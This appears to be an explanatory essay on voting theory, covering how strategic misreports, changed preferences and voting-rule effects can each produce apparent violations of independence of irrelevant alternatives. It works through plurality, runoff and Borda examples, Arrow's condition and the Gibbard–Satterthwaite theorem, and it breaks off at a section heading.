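# Telling strategic voting from changed preferences when ballots seem to violate independence of irrelevant alternatives

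## Preferences, ballots and three voting rules

A voter who chooses candidate A when only A and B are running may vote for B when a third candidate, C, runs too. This looks inconsistent, because C's arrival seems to have no bearing on whether the voter prefers A or B. An observer may conclude that the voter's preferences changed, but voting theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into a decision, offers two other explanations.

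A preference change is a change in which candidate the voter wants to win. C's campaign may have raised an issue on which B looks better than A, for instance, so that the voter now wants B. With a strategic misreport the preference stays where it was: the voter still wants A most, but expects a vote for B to do more to keep C out. It is also possible that no voter did anything odd. Every ballot reports what its voter wants, and the reversal between A and B arises in the count, because C's presence affects how the rule compares the other two. That can mislead anyone who sees only the totals. (Theorists have a separate notion of consistency for each side of the problem: Arrow's independence condition is a demand on voting rules, contraction consistency a demand on a single chooser.)

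Israel's 1999 election for prime minister is an example of strategic voting. The three main candidates were Ehud Barak, the incumbent Benjamin Netanyahu, and Yitzhak Mordechai, who led a new centre party. Some voters liked Mordechai best and Netanyahu least. Stephenson, Aldrich and Blais (2018) recount in *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting* that these voters moved to Barak as Mordechai's chances fell, and that Mordechai withdrew the day before the vote. Such a voter would have picked Mordechai in a two-way race against Barak, but would have picked Barak when Netanyahu was also running, without changing how they ranked the three candidates.

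### Preferences and ballots

A preference ordering ranks the candidates by how much a voter wants each to win. "ABC" means that a voter wants A most, then B, then C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* sets out the usual conditions: the ranking covers every pair of candidates, no candidate stands above itself, and if A stands above B and B above C, then A stands above C. With three candidates and no ties, six orderings are possible.

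An ordering doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another, as an earlier version of the same entry, also titled *Voting Methods*, points out. One ABC voter may find B almost as good as A, while another may find B barely better than C. Both have the same ordering, but they may have good reason to vote differently.

A ballot is what the voter hands in, which may be a single name or a full ranking, depending on the rule. A sincere ballot reports the voter's preference ordering as far as the rule allows. If the ballot allows only one name, the only sincere ballot is a vote for the favourite, so an ABC voter and an ACB voter hand in the same thing. If the ballot is a ranking, the sincere ballot is the whole ordering.

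Observers see ballots, or more often totals, and have to infer voters' preference orderings from them. Even a sincere vote for A does not show how the voter ranks B and C. If voters may have reasons to vote insincerely, a vote for B does not establish that the voter likes B best.

### Sincere and strategic voters

Blais and Gschwend (2010) define a strategic voter as someone who decides based on both preferences and expectations about the outcome, while a sincere voter decides on preferences alone. A voter with no beliefs about how others will vote therefore cannot vote strategically. Surugue and Destercke (2026), in *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, separate the voter's true ordering, the ballot and the information about other people's votes. They also stress that this information is usually poor, because polls reach only part of the electorate and some respondents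 are undecided.

A strategic voter chooses a ballot for its expected effect on the result, given how others may vote. A strategic misreport is a ballot that departs from the sincere one because the voter expects a better result from it. Strategic voters do not always misreport, because they often find that their best ballot is the sincere one.

In a two-candidate race, voting for the less-liked candidate can only help that candidate win, so a vote for A over B is fairly good evidence that the voter prefers A. Laboratory results support this. In *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010) assigned 734 participants in France and Canada positions on a line from 0 to 20. They paid each participant 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance to the winning candidate, so they knew which candidates each participant preferred.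 When an election came down to two finalists, 94 percent of votes went to the one whose victory would pay the voter more. About 5 percent went to the other finalist, in no clear pattern, and the rest were spoiled. A single odd ballot may therefore also be a mistake.

When there are three candidates and the one with the most votes wins, supporters of the two strongest candidates still have no reason to desert them. Stephenson and colleagues calculate that at least two-thirds of voters would therefore make the same choice whether they reasoned sincerely or strategically, so their votes alone cannot show which way they reasoned.

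In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) used Japanese general-election data to estimate that between 63.4 and 84.9 percent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 percent voted for someone other than their favourite. Their 2010 draft explains that only strategic voters cast such votes, but a strategic voter may still vote for their favourite. They criticise earlier empirical work for measuring only the misreports and calling the result strategic voting.

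The complaint is fair, but the narrower usage has a long history. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, defined strategic voting as securing a preferred outcome by misrepresenting one's preferences. He proved that voters can sometimes do this under any rule with at least three possible winners, no dictator and no element of chance, which includes all the rules below. Many political scientists also use "strategic" only for voters who desert their favourite. Readers need to check which of the two quantities a figure for "strategic voting" measures, since in the Japanese case they differ by a factor of at least fifteen.

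Some voters will not misreport their preferences even when doing so would get them a better result. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) mentions Australian parties whose own supporters "punished" them for handing out tactical voting instructions. Such voters may value the vote as an expression of support, regardless of its effect on the result. Bandwagon voters, by contrast, go with the likely winner and hardly consult their preferences. When a bandwagon voter moves from A to B, the move is neither a preference change nor a strategic misreport, because the voter has not come to prefer B and is not trying to get a better result.

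### Counting one electorate three ways

Electorate 1 has 100 voters, of whom 31 rank the candidates ABC, 12 BAC, 17 BCA and 40 CBA. Suppose for now that everyone votes sincerely.

Under plurality voting, also known as first past the post, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. C gets 40 votes, A gets 31, and B gets 29 (12 plus 17). C wins, although 60 of the 100 voters ranked another candidate first.

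Two-round runoff voting, which France uses to elect its president, begins in the same way. A candidate with more than half the votes wins immediately. Otherwise the top two go through to a second round, in which everyone votes again. No candidate in Electorate 1 reaches 51 votes, so B is eliminated and C and A go through. The 12 BAC voters now vote for A and the 17 BCA voters for C, and C beats A by 57 to 43.

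Instant-runoff voting is also called ranked-choice voting, the alternative vote or the Hare rule. Voters go to the polls once and rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate on it. This repeats until someone has a majority. Australia elects its House of Representatives this way. In Electorate 1, B has the fewest first choices and drops out, and the transfers give the same 57 to 43 result.

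| Voters | Ordering | Sincere first choice | Vote once B is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | ABC | A | A |
| 12 | BAC | B | A |
| 17 | BCA | B | C |
| 40 | CBA | C | C |
| Total | | C 40, A 31, B 29 | C 57, A 43 |

All three rules elect C, and B finishes last under each, although no voter ranks B last. Instant runoff counts a voter's second choice only after their first choice is eliminated, so B's 71 second-place rankings never count. *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems* (2026) illustrates a related feature of the rule, which is that head-to-head results alone do not determine the winner, because the outcome also depends on how many voters rank each candidate first. It compares two sets of rankings with the same head-to-head results, in which 60 percent of voters prefer A to B and the other two pairs split evenly.

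The two runoff rules agree here because, with three candidates, dropping the last one is the same as keeping the top two. With four candidates, the rules can choose different winners. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 19 voters rank four candidates: 7 rank them ABCD, 5 BCDA, 4 DBCA and 3 CDAB. In a two-round runoff, A and B advance, and A wins 10 to 9. Under instant-runoff voting, C drops out first and C's 3 ballots pass to D, who then has 7 to B's 5. B drops out next, B's ballots also pass to D, and D beats A 12 to 7.

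Even with three candidates, the agreement between the two-round and instant-runoff rules holds only for a fixed set of rankings. In a two-round election, voters cast a new ballot after seeing the first result, and it need not be consistent with their first. A supporter of a strong candidate can cast a push-over vote in the first round, for a weak candidate who would be an easy opponent, and then vote for the favourite in the second. An instant-runoff voter submits one ranking and cannot change it during the count. The two rules therefore reward different misreports. They also produce different evidence, since a two-round election records up to two votes per person and an instant runoff records a single ranking.

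### One voter among the 31

The following sections examine the ballots of one of the 31 voters who rank ABC. An ordering doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another, so this voter also needs utilities, which are numbers for how much each result is worth to them: 10 if A wins, 6 if B wins and 0 if C wins. The utility of 6 means that the voter would be just as content with B for certain as with a gamble that gave A a 60 percent chance and C a 40 percent chance, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The voter therefore prefers B to a coin toss between A and C.

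Utilities and beliefs together give a rule for choosing a ballot. Van der Straeten and colleagues write it, in slightly different notation, as

W(v) = Σ p(c, v) × u(c)

Here v is a possible ballot, u(c) is the voter's utility if candidate c wins, and p(c, v) is the voter's estimate of the probability that c wins if the voter casts ballot v. The sum runs over all the candidates, and the strategic voter picks the ballot with the highest W.

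Suppose first that only A and B stand. If a vote for A rather than B raises A's chance of winning by d, it lowers B's by the same amount, and the voter gains 10d − 6d = 4d. This is positive however small d is and regardless of the polls, so the voter picks A.

If C also stands, under plurality, and the voter knows that everyone else will vote sincerely, the other 99 votes are 40 for C, 30 for A and 29 for B. C wins whatever this voter does, so every ballot has an expected utility of 0 and the formula does not favor any of them. A vote for B would be consistent with strategic voting, but so would any other vote, so it would be poor evidence of strategy. The theory can make a prediction only if the voter is unsure of the totals, as real voters are. The experimenters therefore assumed that voters allow for a small chance that somebody else will vote unexpectedly.

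A voter who is unsure how others will vote gains 10 if their vote turns a C victory into an A victory, and 6 if it turns a C victory into a B victory. A compromise vote for B to keep out C gives up some chance of the larger gain for a better chance of the smaller one, so it makes sense only if the voter thinks B is more likely than A to beat C. The sincere totals give no reason to think so, since A is two votes ahead of B. If this voter does switch to B under plurality for strategic reasons, they must have expected different totals, perhaps because of a poll that put B in second place.

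## Is the voting rule or the voter inconsistent?

A "violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives" can mean that the winner changes when a losing candidate drops out, or that one person's ballots reverse, as in the switch from A to B. A voting rule can produce the first even when every voter ranks the remaining candidates as before, so the rule is the first thing to check.

### What Arrow's condition compares

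The economist Kenneth Arrow studied procedures that turn the orderings of a fixed group of people, over a fixed list of candidates, into one collective or "social" ordering. Theorists call a list with one ordering for each voter a profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out Arrow's independence condition in what is now its standard form. Write f for the procedure, P and P* for two profiles, and P|{x, y} for what is left of P after striking out everything except how each voter ranks x against y. The condition is:

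For all candidates x and y and all profiles P and P*, if P|{x, y} = P*|{x, y}, then f(P)|{x, y} = f(P*)|{x, y}.

In words, if every voter ranks x against y the same way in both profiles, the social ranking of x against y must also be the same in both, even if voters rank the other candidates differently.

Arrow's condition compares two profiles, P and P*, with the same list of candidates. It places no demand on voters, who may hold any ordering in P and any other in P*. Only the procedure f can satisfy or violate the condition, so a voter who switches from A to B cannot violate it.

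Voting rules normally fail independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that with more than two candidates, no procedure can satisfy independence while also accepting any combination of voters' orderings, always returning an ordering, respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator. Maskin (2024) points out in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that virtually every rule in use accepts any combination of orderings, respects unanimity and has no dictator, but very few satisfy independence.

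Comparing candidates by majority satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the result between x and y depends only on how many voters prefer each to the other. But majority preferences can form a cycle. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so there is no social ordering.

### The candidate who dies

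Arrow caused some of the confusion. To motivate the condition, he imagined a candidate dying after the polls and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is natural to picture everyone's preferences staying the same while one candidate becomes unavailable. That example has one profile of preferences and two lists of candidates, whereas Arrow's condition compares two profiles over the same list. Blin (1976) calls the example unrelated to the condition, credits Plott and Hansson with noticing this, and suggests "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" as a more accurate name. Hansson thought Arrow had mistaken his condition for another one, but Bordes and Tideman later took the contrary view, so the question is not quite settled.

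The dead candidate does illustrate the condition that if x wins from a list of candidates, x must still win after some of the losers are dropped. In *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) trace this condition to the mathematician John Nash. They also call it "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but add in a footnote that it is not equivalent to Arrow's condition.

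The Borda count can fail Arrow's independence condition even if striking a losing candidate never changes the winner. With three candidates, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third. In an example of Maskin's, 45 percent of voters rank the candidates xzy and 55 percent rank them yxz, so per hundred voters x has 245 points, y has 210 and z has 145. Suppose z dies, and officials strike z from the table but keep the points already awarded. Then x still wins, because striking a loser leaves the other totals unchanged. But this procedure fails Arrow's condition, because if the 45 percent had ranked the candidates xyz, y would have beaten x by 255 to 245, even though every voter would still rank x against y as before.

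If the officials recalculate the points for two candidates, the procedure also fails the removal condition. Dasgupta and Maskin (2019), in *Elections and Strategic Voting*, calculate that y then beats x by 155 to 145.

A rule can also satisfy Arrow's condition and still change the winner when a loser drops out, though only if the rule is silly. Suppose officials adopt one voter's ordering whenever three candidates stand, and another voter's whenever two stand. For any fixed list of candidates, this rule satisfies Arrow's condition, because the social ranking of x and y depends only on how one voter ranks them. But dropping a loser from the list of three can change the winner, because the other voter's ordering then decides the result.

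### Removing A from Electorate 1

Electorate 1 elects C under plurality, two-round runoff and instant-runoff voting when everyone votes sincerely. A is then removed, while every voter's ranking of B and C stays the same.

| Voters | Ordering | First choice | Ordering without A | First choice without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | ABC | A | BC | B |
| 12 | BAC | B | BC | B |
| 17 | BCA | B | BC | B |
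| 40 | CBA | C | CB | C |
| Total | | C 40, A 31, B 29 | | B 60, C 40 |

With only two candidates left, all three rules elect whoever has more votes, so B wins by 60 to 40. Removing A, who would have lost anyway, changes the winner from C to B, even though nobody has changed their mind or voted insincerely. Sixty voters preferred B to C, but 31 of them ranked A first, and none of the rules counts those 31 voters' preference for B over C while A is still in the race.

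This violates the removal condition. Maskin turns it into a violation of Arrow's own condition by treating a candidate who is not running as one whom every voter ranks last. If P is Electorate 1 and P* is the same electorate with A moved to the bottom of every ordering, P* has 60 BCA voters and 40 CBA voters. Every voter ranks B against C the same way in P and P*, but plurality places C above B in P, by 40 votes to 29, and B above C in P*, by 60 to 40. If the runoff rules rank candidates by how long they last, they also place C above B in P, where B is eliminated first, and B above C in P*, where B has an outright majority. All three rules therefore fail Arrow's condition as well.

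Dasgupta and Maskin give a similar example in which 40 percent of voters rank Donald Trump above John Kasich above Marco Rubio, 35 percent rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 25 percent rank them Kasich, Rubio, Trump. Trump wins under plurality, although either rival would beat him head to head. With a runoff, Kasich is eliminated and Rubio beats Trump. But if Trump, who loses that runoff, were not in the race, Kasich would beat Rubio 65 to 35. Dasgupta and Maskin invented the percentages, though they cite polls from 2016 as evidence that Trump would have lost the two-way contests.

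People disagree about whether such a failure is a defect. Maskin defends independence as protection against spoilers, candidates who cannot win but change who does. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, objects that the word "irrelevant" makes the condition sound more reasonable than it is. It would be odd for the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election to depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and what voters thought of him was relevant in the ordinary sense.

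Maskin also finds Arrow's condition too strict. A voter's placing a third candidate between x and y is some evidence that the voter sees a large gap between them, and a good rule might use that evidence. He proposes requiring the social ranking of x and y to stay the same only when each voter keeps both the order of x and y and the number of candidates between them.

All three rules fail even this weaker test in Electorate 1. Suppose only the 31 ABC voters change their ordering, moving A from the top to the bottom. They rank no candidate between B and C before or after, and the other 69 orderings stay the same. B still goes from trailing C to beating C 60 to 40 under all three rules, so the reversal cannot be justified as a response to how strongly voters prefer B to C.

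Majority comparison produces no such reversal in this electorate. B beats A 69 to 31 and C 60 to 40, so B wins whether or not A stands.

### When voters fill in new ballots

The calculation that deleted A kept each voter's ordering of the other candidates fixed. When a candidate actually withdraws before an election, voters face a shorter list, and they may also have learned something, changed their tactics or decided not to vote.

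How much officials could work out without a new vote depends on the type of ballot. With complete instant-runoff ballots, they could cross out A, recount, and find that B beats C by 60 to 40. A plurality ballot names only one candidate, so discarding the 31 ballots marked A would leave C ahead of B by 40 to 29, even though B would win a new vote. In that vote, the 31 people who had chosen A would choose B. They would change their ballots without changing their preferences, and they would not be voting strategically, since B would be their sincere choice among the remaining candidates.

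The totals can still show that some voters changed their preferences or voted strategically. Suppose the same 100 people vote under plurality before and after A's withdrawal, sincerely and with unchanged orderings. Everyone who voted for B or C the first time will vote for the same candidate again, so neither candidate's total can fall. B's rise from 29 to 60, with C steady at 40, fits this. If B instead received 70 votes and C 30, at least ten people must have switched from C to B, and removing A from the count would not explain the switch. They may have come to prefer B, or they may have ranked the candidates BCA all along and voted for C the first time only to keep A out.

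This test detects only net movement. If five voters switched from B to C and five from C to B, the totals would stay the same. The test also fails if different people turn out for the two votes.

If fixed rankings can reproduce a reversal in the vote totals, the reversal doesn't require any voter to have changed, although some may have changed. But when one person votes for A against B, and then for B in a race where A is still running, the counting method can't explain the switch, because counting starts only after the ballot is cast. The voting rule can affect that ballot only by giving the voter a reason to mark a different name.

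### Consistency for a single chooser

Contraction consistency is the condition that such a voter seems to break. Write K(S) for what a person chooses from a set of options S. The condition is:

If K(T) = x, and S is a smaller set that lies within T and still contains x, then K(S) = x.

Someone who thinks x is the best option on a list has no reason to reject it when the list gets shorter, as long as x is still on it. The voter from Electorate 1 who ranks ABC, and who switches to B when C runs, has K({A, B}) = A and K({A, B, C}) = B. This violates contraction consistency, which requires a voter who chooses B from {A, B, C} to choose B from {A, B} too. No single ordering of the candidates could produce both choices if the voter always chose the highest-ranked candidate available.

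Dasgupta and Maskin use a removal condition of the same form, but apply it to the electorate instead of a person. By that standard, Electorate 1 is inconsistent under all three rules because it "chooses" C from {A, B, C} but B from {B, C}, even though each of its 100 voters is consistent. The economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow in 1954 for carrying properties of individual choice over to collective choice. It is no safer to infer from an inconsistent result that the voters are inconsistent.

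### What the voter is choosing

The breach of contraction consistency depends on reading a ballot as a choice between candidates. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen gives a general reason to distrust that reading. He argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012), he concludes that the idea is bizarre, and lists contraction consistency among the conditions that rely on it.

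Sen's best-known example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) recount in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, has the same pattern as the voter's choices. A dinner guest may take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and politely takes nothing. Had there been two apples, the guest would have taken one. So the guest picks nothing over an apple from the smaller set, but picks that same apple over nothing from the larger set. This breaks contraction consistency, but the choices no longer seem inconsistent once we know that the guest wants an apple but does not want to take the last one.

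We can make sense of the voter without any such rule of manners. Bossert and Suzumura discuss another of Sen's examples, in which a host's offer of cocaine puts a visitor off coming to tea, and observe that the things a person chooses may not be the things the person has preferences about. This observation fits voting better. A voter chooses a ballot but has preferences about who wins, and the ballot's effect on the result depends on the voting rule and on everybody else's ballots.

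The voter's utility is 10 if A wins, 6 if B wins and 0 if C wins. For simplicity, the example assumes that the voter knows how the other 99 people will vote and that a coin toss settles ties. In a two-way race, the others split 50 for A and 49 for B. In a three-way plurality race, they split 45 for B, 45 for C and 9 for A.

| Race | Ballot | Result | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A wins | 10 |
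| A against B | B | Coin toss between A and B | 8 |
| A, B and C | A | Coin toss between B and C | 3 |
| A, B and C | B | B wins | 6 |
| A, B and C | C | C wins | 0 |

The voter's best ballot is A in the two-way race and B in the three-way race. Both choices follow from one unchanged ranking of results, from best to worst: a certain win for A, the toss between A and B, a certain win for B, the toss between B and C, and a certain win for C. Contraction consistency does not apply to these choices, because it requires the smaller set of results to lie inside the larger one, and these two sets have no results in common. A win for A was available in the two-way race, but no ballot could have produced it in the three-way race, so the voter did not turn it down there.

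Uncertainty about the totals complicates the calculation but not the point.

### Can redescription excuse anything?

A sceptic may object to counting "voting for B while C is running" and "voting for B while C is not" as different options. If they are, no two choices ever involve the same options, so nobody can violate contraction consistency and any ballot can be excused as strategic.

The worry would be justified if the analyst could redescribe the options at will, but the results in the table follow from the rule and the other 99 votes, not from how the voter actually voted. So strategy cannot explain every ballot. Suppose the others split 45 for A, 44 for B and 10 for C. A vote for A or C elects A, and a vote for B forces a coin toss between A and B. These are the same two results as in the two-way race, although C is on the ballot. A voter who chose A in that race and B here has picked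 a result they passed over before. If they knew the totals, they have changed their preference, made a mistake or wanted something from the vote besides the result.

Bossert and Suzumura's theory shows why an analyst should specify the norm before seeing the choices. They represent a norm as a list of forbidden choices, each naming a set of options and one that a person may not take from it. A person's choices are rational if some preference relation ranks what they took at least as high as everything the norm allowed. They prove exactly which patterns of choice pass this test for a given norm, and some fail. But they place almost no restriction on what the norm may be, so an analyst who wrote it after seeing the choices could forbid whatever the person did not take, and any behaviour would pass.

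An observer can likewise easily invent beliefs for a voter that fit the ballot. The table stipulates what the voter knew, but in a real election the observer has to find out. A strategic explanation is therefore only as good as the independent evidence of what the voter expected, such as polls from the time or a survey that asked the voter who was likely to win.

Strategic voting can't explain some ballots, whatever the voter believed about how others would vote. In a plurality election, a voter who prefers A to B and B to C can never get a better result by voting for C than by voting for A. In a two-round election, the same vote might make sense as a "push-over" vote, meant to give A a weaker opponent in the runoff, so researchers have to identify the ballots that strategy can't explain separately for each rule.

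### Is a preference anything more than a choice?

All this assumes that voters have preferences distinct from their ballots, an assumption some economists would reject. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only ways of redescribing what people do. They defend mentalism, which treats preferences and beliefs as real phenomena that explain behaviour, much as physicists treat electrons.

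Their main opponents are Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who published a defence of "mindless economics" in 2008. As Dietrich and List report it, Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only evidence about choices should count in testing an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On this view, it seems pointless to ask whether someone who votes for B has come to prefer B or still prefers A but wants to keep C out, because both explanations imply the same vote.

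Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived. A science also doesn't have to stick with one kind of evidence, since instruments and experiments keep making new things observable. Dietrich and List accept that two theories can fit all the evidence so far and still disagree about something unobserved. Researchers can then look for new evidence on which the theories would differ.

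It is fairly easy to tell whether a voter who switched from A to B changed preferences or voted strategically. If C withdraws, someone who has come to prefer B will still vote for B, while someone who only wanted to keep C out will go back to A. Another test is to let the voter alone choose the winner. Maskin describes this as the standard check on a claimed ranking. If someone says they prefer x to y, one offers them both and sees which they take.

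These tests use only choices, so a behaviourist can accept them. Strategic voting and changed preferences imply the same ballot in one election but different choices in some other situations, so they are different theories by Gul and Pesendorfer's own standard. The objection applies only to an analyst who treats the ballot as the only choice that counts.

Separating what the voter wants from what the voter expects allows the preference to stay fixed when the candidates or the polls change, and also predicts which way a given poll should move the vote. A behaviourist could say instead that the voter prefers A to B when two candidates stand and B to A when three do. This describes the two ballots correctly. But if the same voter, with the same three candidates, returns to A after a poll that puts A ahead of B, the preference would have to vary with the polls as well as with the list of candidates.

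Sometimes the only surviving evidence is one anonymous ballot. A mentalist would say there is a fact about what that voter wanted, though nobody can now discover it, while a strict behaviourist would say there is no such fact. Either way, the ballot does not show that the voter's preferences changed.

### When do rules reward misreports?

In the table above, one voter had a good reason to abandon A under plurality. Gibbard's 1973 result, which the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, shows that, under broad conditions, no voting rule can remove all such reasons.

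Let f be a rule that picks one winner from every profile, without using chance. A voter can manipulate f at a profile if, with everyone else's ballot held fixed, submitting some ordering other than their true one produces a winner whom they truly prefer. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can do this at any profile. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is then:

If at least three candidates can win, and voters may submit any ordering, then f is strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial.

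A dictatorial rule is one under which a particular voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins. The theorem covers plurality and the two runoff rules once they have some fixed way of breaking ties. (For the two-round runoff, this treats each voter as following one ordering through both rounds.)

Electorate 1 shows how such an opportunity can arise from a failure of independence. If the 31 ABC voters all voted as though A were not standing and placed B first, B would beat C by 60 to 40 under any of the three rules, the same result as without A. The 31 would then get their second choice instead of their last. One of them acting alone could not change the result, but if they switched one at a time, at some point a single ballot would change the winner from C to B. The voter who casts that ballot is in the position the theorem describes.

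The theorem's original proofs made a similar connection in general. Given a strategy-proof rule, one can compare x with y by moving both to the top of every voter's ordering, keeping each voter's preference between them, and seeing which one the rule elects. Comparing every pair this way gives a social ordering that meets Arrow's conditions, including independence, so by Arrow's theorem there must be a dictator. This is one reason to want independence in a voting rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Iain McLean defends independence on the ground that rules without it are grossly manipulable.

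Still, independence and strategy-proofness are different properties, and Dasgupta and Maskin give examples of rules that satisfy one but not the other. They use the removal version of independence, and they count a rule as strategy-proof only if no group of voters can gain by misreporting together.

Range voting, in which voters grade each candidate from 1 to 10 and the highest total wins, satisfies the removal condition because removing a losing candidate doesn't change the other candidates' grades. But a voter who honestly rates x at 8 and y at 7 has a strong incentive to write 10 and 1 instead, even when x and y are the only candidates.

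The Borda count can be strategy-proof without satisfying the removal condition if voters are confined to the orderings xyz, yzx and zxy. No permitted ballot then lets a voter help a candidate they prefer catch up with the leader. But if 35 voters hold xyz, 33 hold yzx and 32 hold zxy, x wins with 202 points to 201 for y and 197 for z, and if y drops out, z beats x by 65 to 35. Strategy-proofness here does not contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies when voters may submit any of the six orderings.

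Dasgupta and Maskin require both properties and add that the rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, never elect someone whom every voter ranks below another candidate, and almost always produce a clear winner. They prove that if any rule meets all these conditions on a given set of permitted orderings, it is majority rule, which elects the candidate who beats each rival head to head. The sets on which this is possible are those where majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The four orderings in Electorate 1 form such a set, and majority rule elects B there. In their 2019 manuscript, Dasgupta and Maskin drop independence and find that one other rule, the Borda count, can qualify when there are three candidates and each is ranked in the middle in at least one permitted ordering.

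The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has limited bearing on the ABC voter who switched to B. It does not establish how often voters have a reason to misreport their preferences, whether voters could tell from the polls when they had a reason to, or which misreport would help the voter.

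## Plurality voting: which switches can strategy explain?

A plurality ballot, unlike an instant-runoff ballot, has no room for a second choice. The usual strategic misreport is a compromise, which means voting for a less-liked candidate to keep out someone worse. The political scientist Maurice Duverger gave the best-known account of this in 1954. As Pons and Tricaud (2018) summarise it in *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, voters do not want to waste their votes, so they usually vote for one of the two front-runners. An ABC voter who thinks A has no chance will therefore vote for B, and will look to an observer like someone who has come to prefer B.

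The idea of a wasted vote is imprecise, since almost no single vote changes the result of a large election. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, assume that voters act on their preferences and on how likely they think each pair of candidates is to be in contention for victory. The second factor involves pivot probabilities, the chances that one more vote decides the contest between two given candidates.

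### When a vote for B beats a vote for A

The pivot probability between A and B is p(AB), and p(AC) and p(BC) are the pivot probabilities for the other two pairs. Three-way ties are rare enough to ignore, and in a large electorate an extra vote is about equally likely to matter for either candidate in a pair. The table shows an ABC voter's expected gain from each ballot, compared with not voting.

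| Close contest | Vote for A | Vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | + p(AB)·(uA − uB) | − p(AB)·(uA − uB) |
| A against C | + p(AC)·(uA − uC) | 0 |
| B against C | 0 | + p(BC)·(uB − uC) |

A vote for B is better when its column has the larger sum. Rearranged, the condition is:

p(BC)·(uB − uC) > 2·p(AB)·(uA − uB) + p(AC)·(uA − uC)

The left side is the value of helping B against C. The right side is the value given up by deserting A, who may then lose to B or to C. The factor of 2 appears because moving a vote from A to B takes one vote from A and gives one to B, which shifts the margin between them by two votes. The margin between C and either of them shifts by only one vote, because C's total doesn't change.

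For the voter whose utilities are 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, the condition becomes 6·p(BC) > 8·p(AB) + 10·p(AC).

| Situation | p(AB) | p(AC) | p(BC) | Left side | Right side | Best vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C are the likely leaders | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.018 | B |
| All three pairs are equally likely | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.036 | A |
| C has withdrawn | above 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8·p(AB) | A |

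The utilities are the same in every row. The voter moves from A to B and back because the polls or the list of candidates changed.

Only the ratios between the probabilities matter. If p(AB) and p(AC) are equal, this voter switches once p(BC) is more than three times as large, and dividing all three by a thousand would not change the voter's choice. In real elections these probabilities are very small. Eggers and Vivyan (2018), in *Who votes more strategically?*, modelled the British constituency of Oxford West and Abingdon in 2010, where the Conservative very narrowly beat the Liberal Democrat. They estimated the chance of a tie between those two at about 8 in 100,000.

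A voter can also switch because the strength of their preferences changed while the order stayed the same. Suppose p(BC) is 0.0025 and the other two are 0.001. With B worth 6, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.018, so the voter stays with A. If a good debate performance raises B to 8, the two sides become 0.020 and 0.014, and the voter switches to B. The voter still wants A to win, so this is not a preference change as defined here, but a change in beliefs did not cause the switch either.

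Campaigns try to influence both parts of the calculation. Myerson and Weber distinguish activities meant to change voters' preferences from those meant to change only their perceptions of each candidate's viability, or chance of winning. A leaflet about B's tax plan is meant to change preferences, while one with a bar chart showing A in a distant third place is meant to change perceptions of viability. Either leaflet could lead an A voter to vote for B.

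### Do voters reason like this?

Few voters probably estimate three probabilities and multiply them. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014) object to the Myerson–Weber model on this ground in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, since people are notoriously bad at estimating probabilities. In their model, a voter considers only which results are possible, given a rough poll, and drops a ballot if another is never worse in those results and sometimes better.

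Their running example has 100 voters, with two candidates on 45 and 40 votes and a third on 15. A supporter of the third candidate thinks the two leaders might be tied, but is sure that the third cannot catch up. Voting for the preferred leader then helps if the leaders are tied and does no harm otherwise. This argument relies only on the voter's ordering of the candidates, not on utilities or probabilities, and leads to the same compromise vote.

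The models differ more when the poll is vague. Surugue and Destercke allow a voter to hold a range of probabilities. Under one of their decision rules, a cautious voter switches only if the expected gain from switching is at least zero under the least favourable probabilities in the range and positive under the most favourable. Suppose the ABC voter puts p(AB) and p(AC) at 0.001, but can only say that p(BC) lies between 0.002 and 0.010. Switching breaks even when p(BC) is 0.003, so a cautious voter stays with A. A voter with the same preferences who has seen the same poll but takes the middle of the range, 0.006, switches to B.

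Eggers and Vivyan suggest that a rule of thumb such as "vote for your favourite viable party" may predict votes better than the full calculation does. Which of these methods a voter uses makes little difference to what a switch reveals, because under all of them the ballot can change with who seems able to win while the preference ordering stays fixed.

### Twelve voters who have to move together

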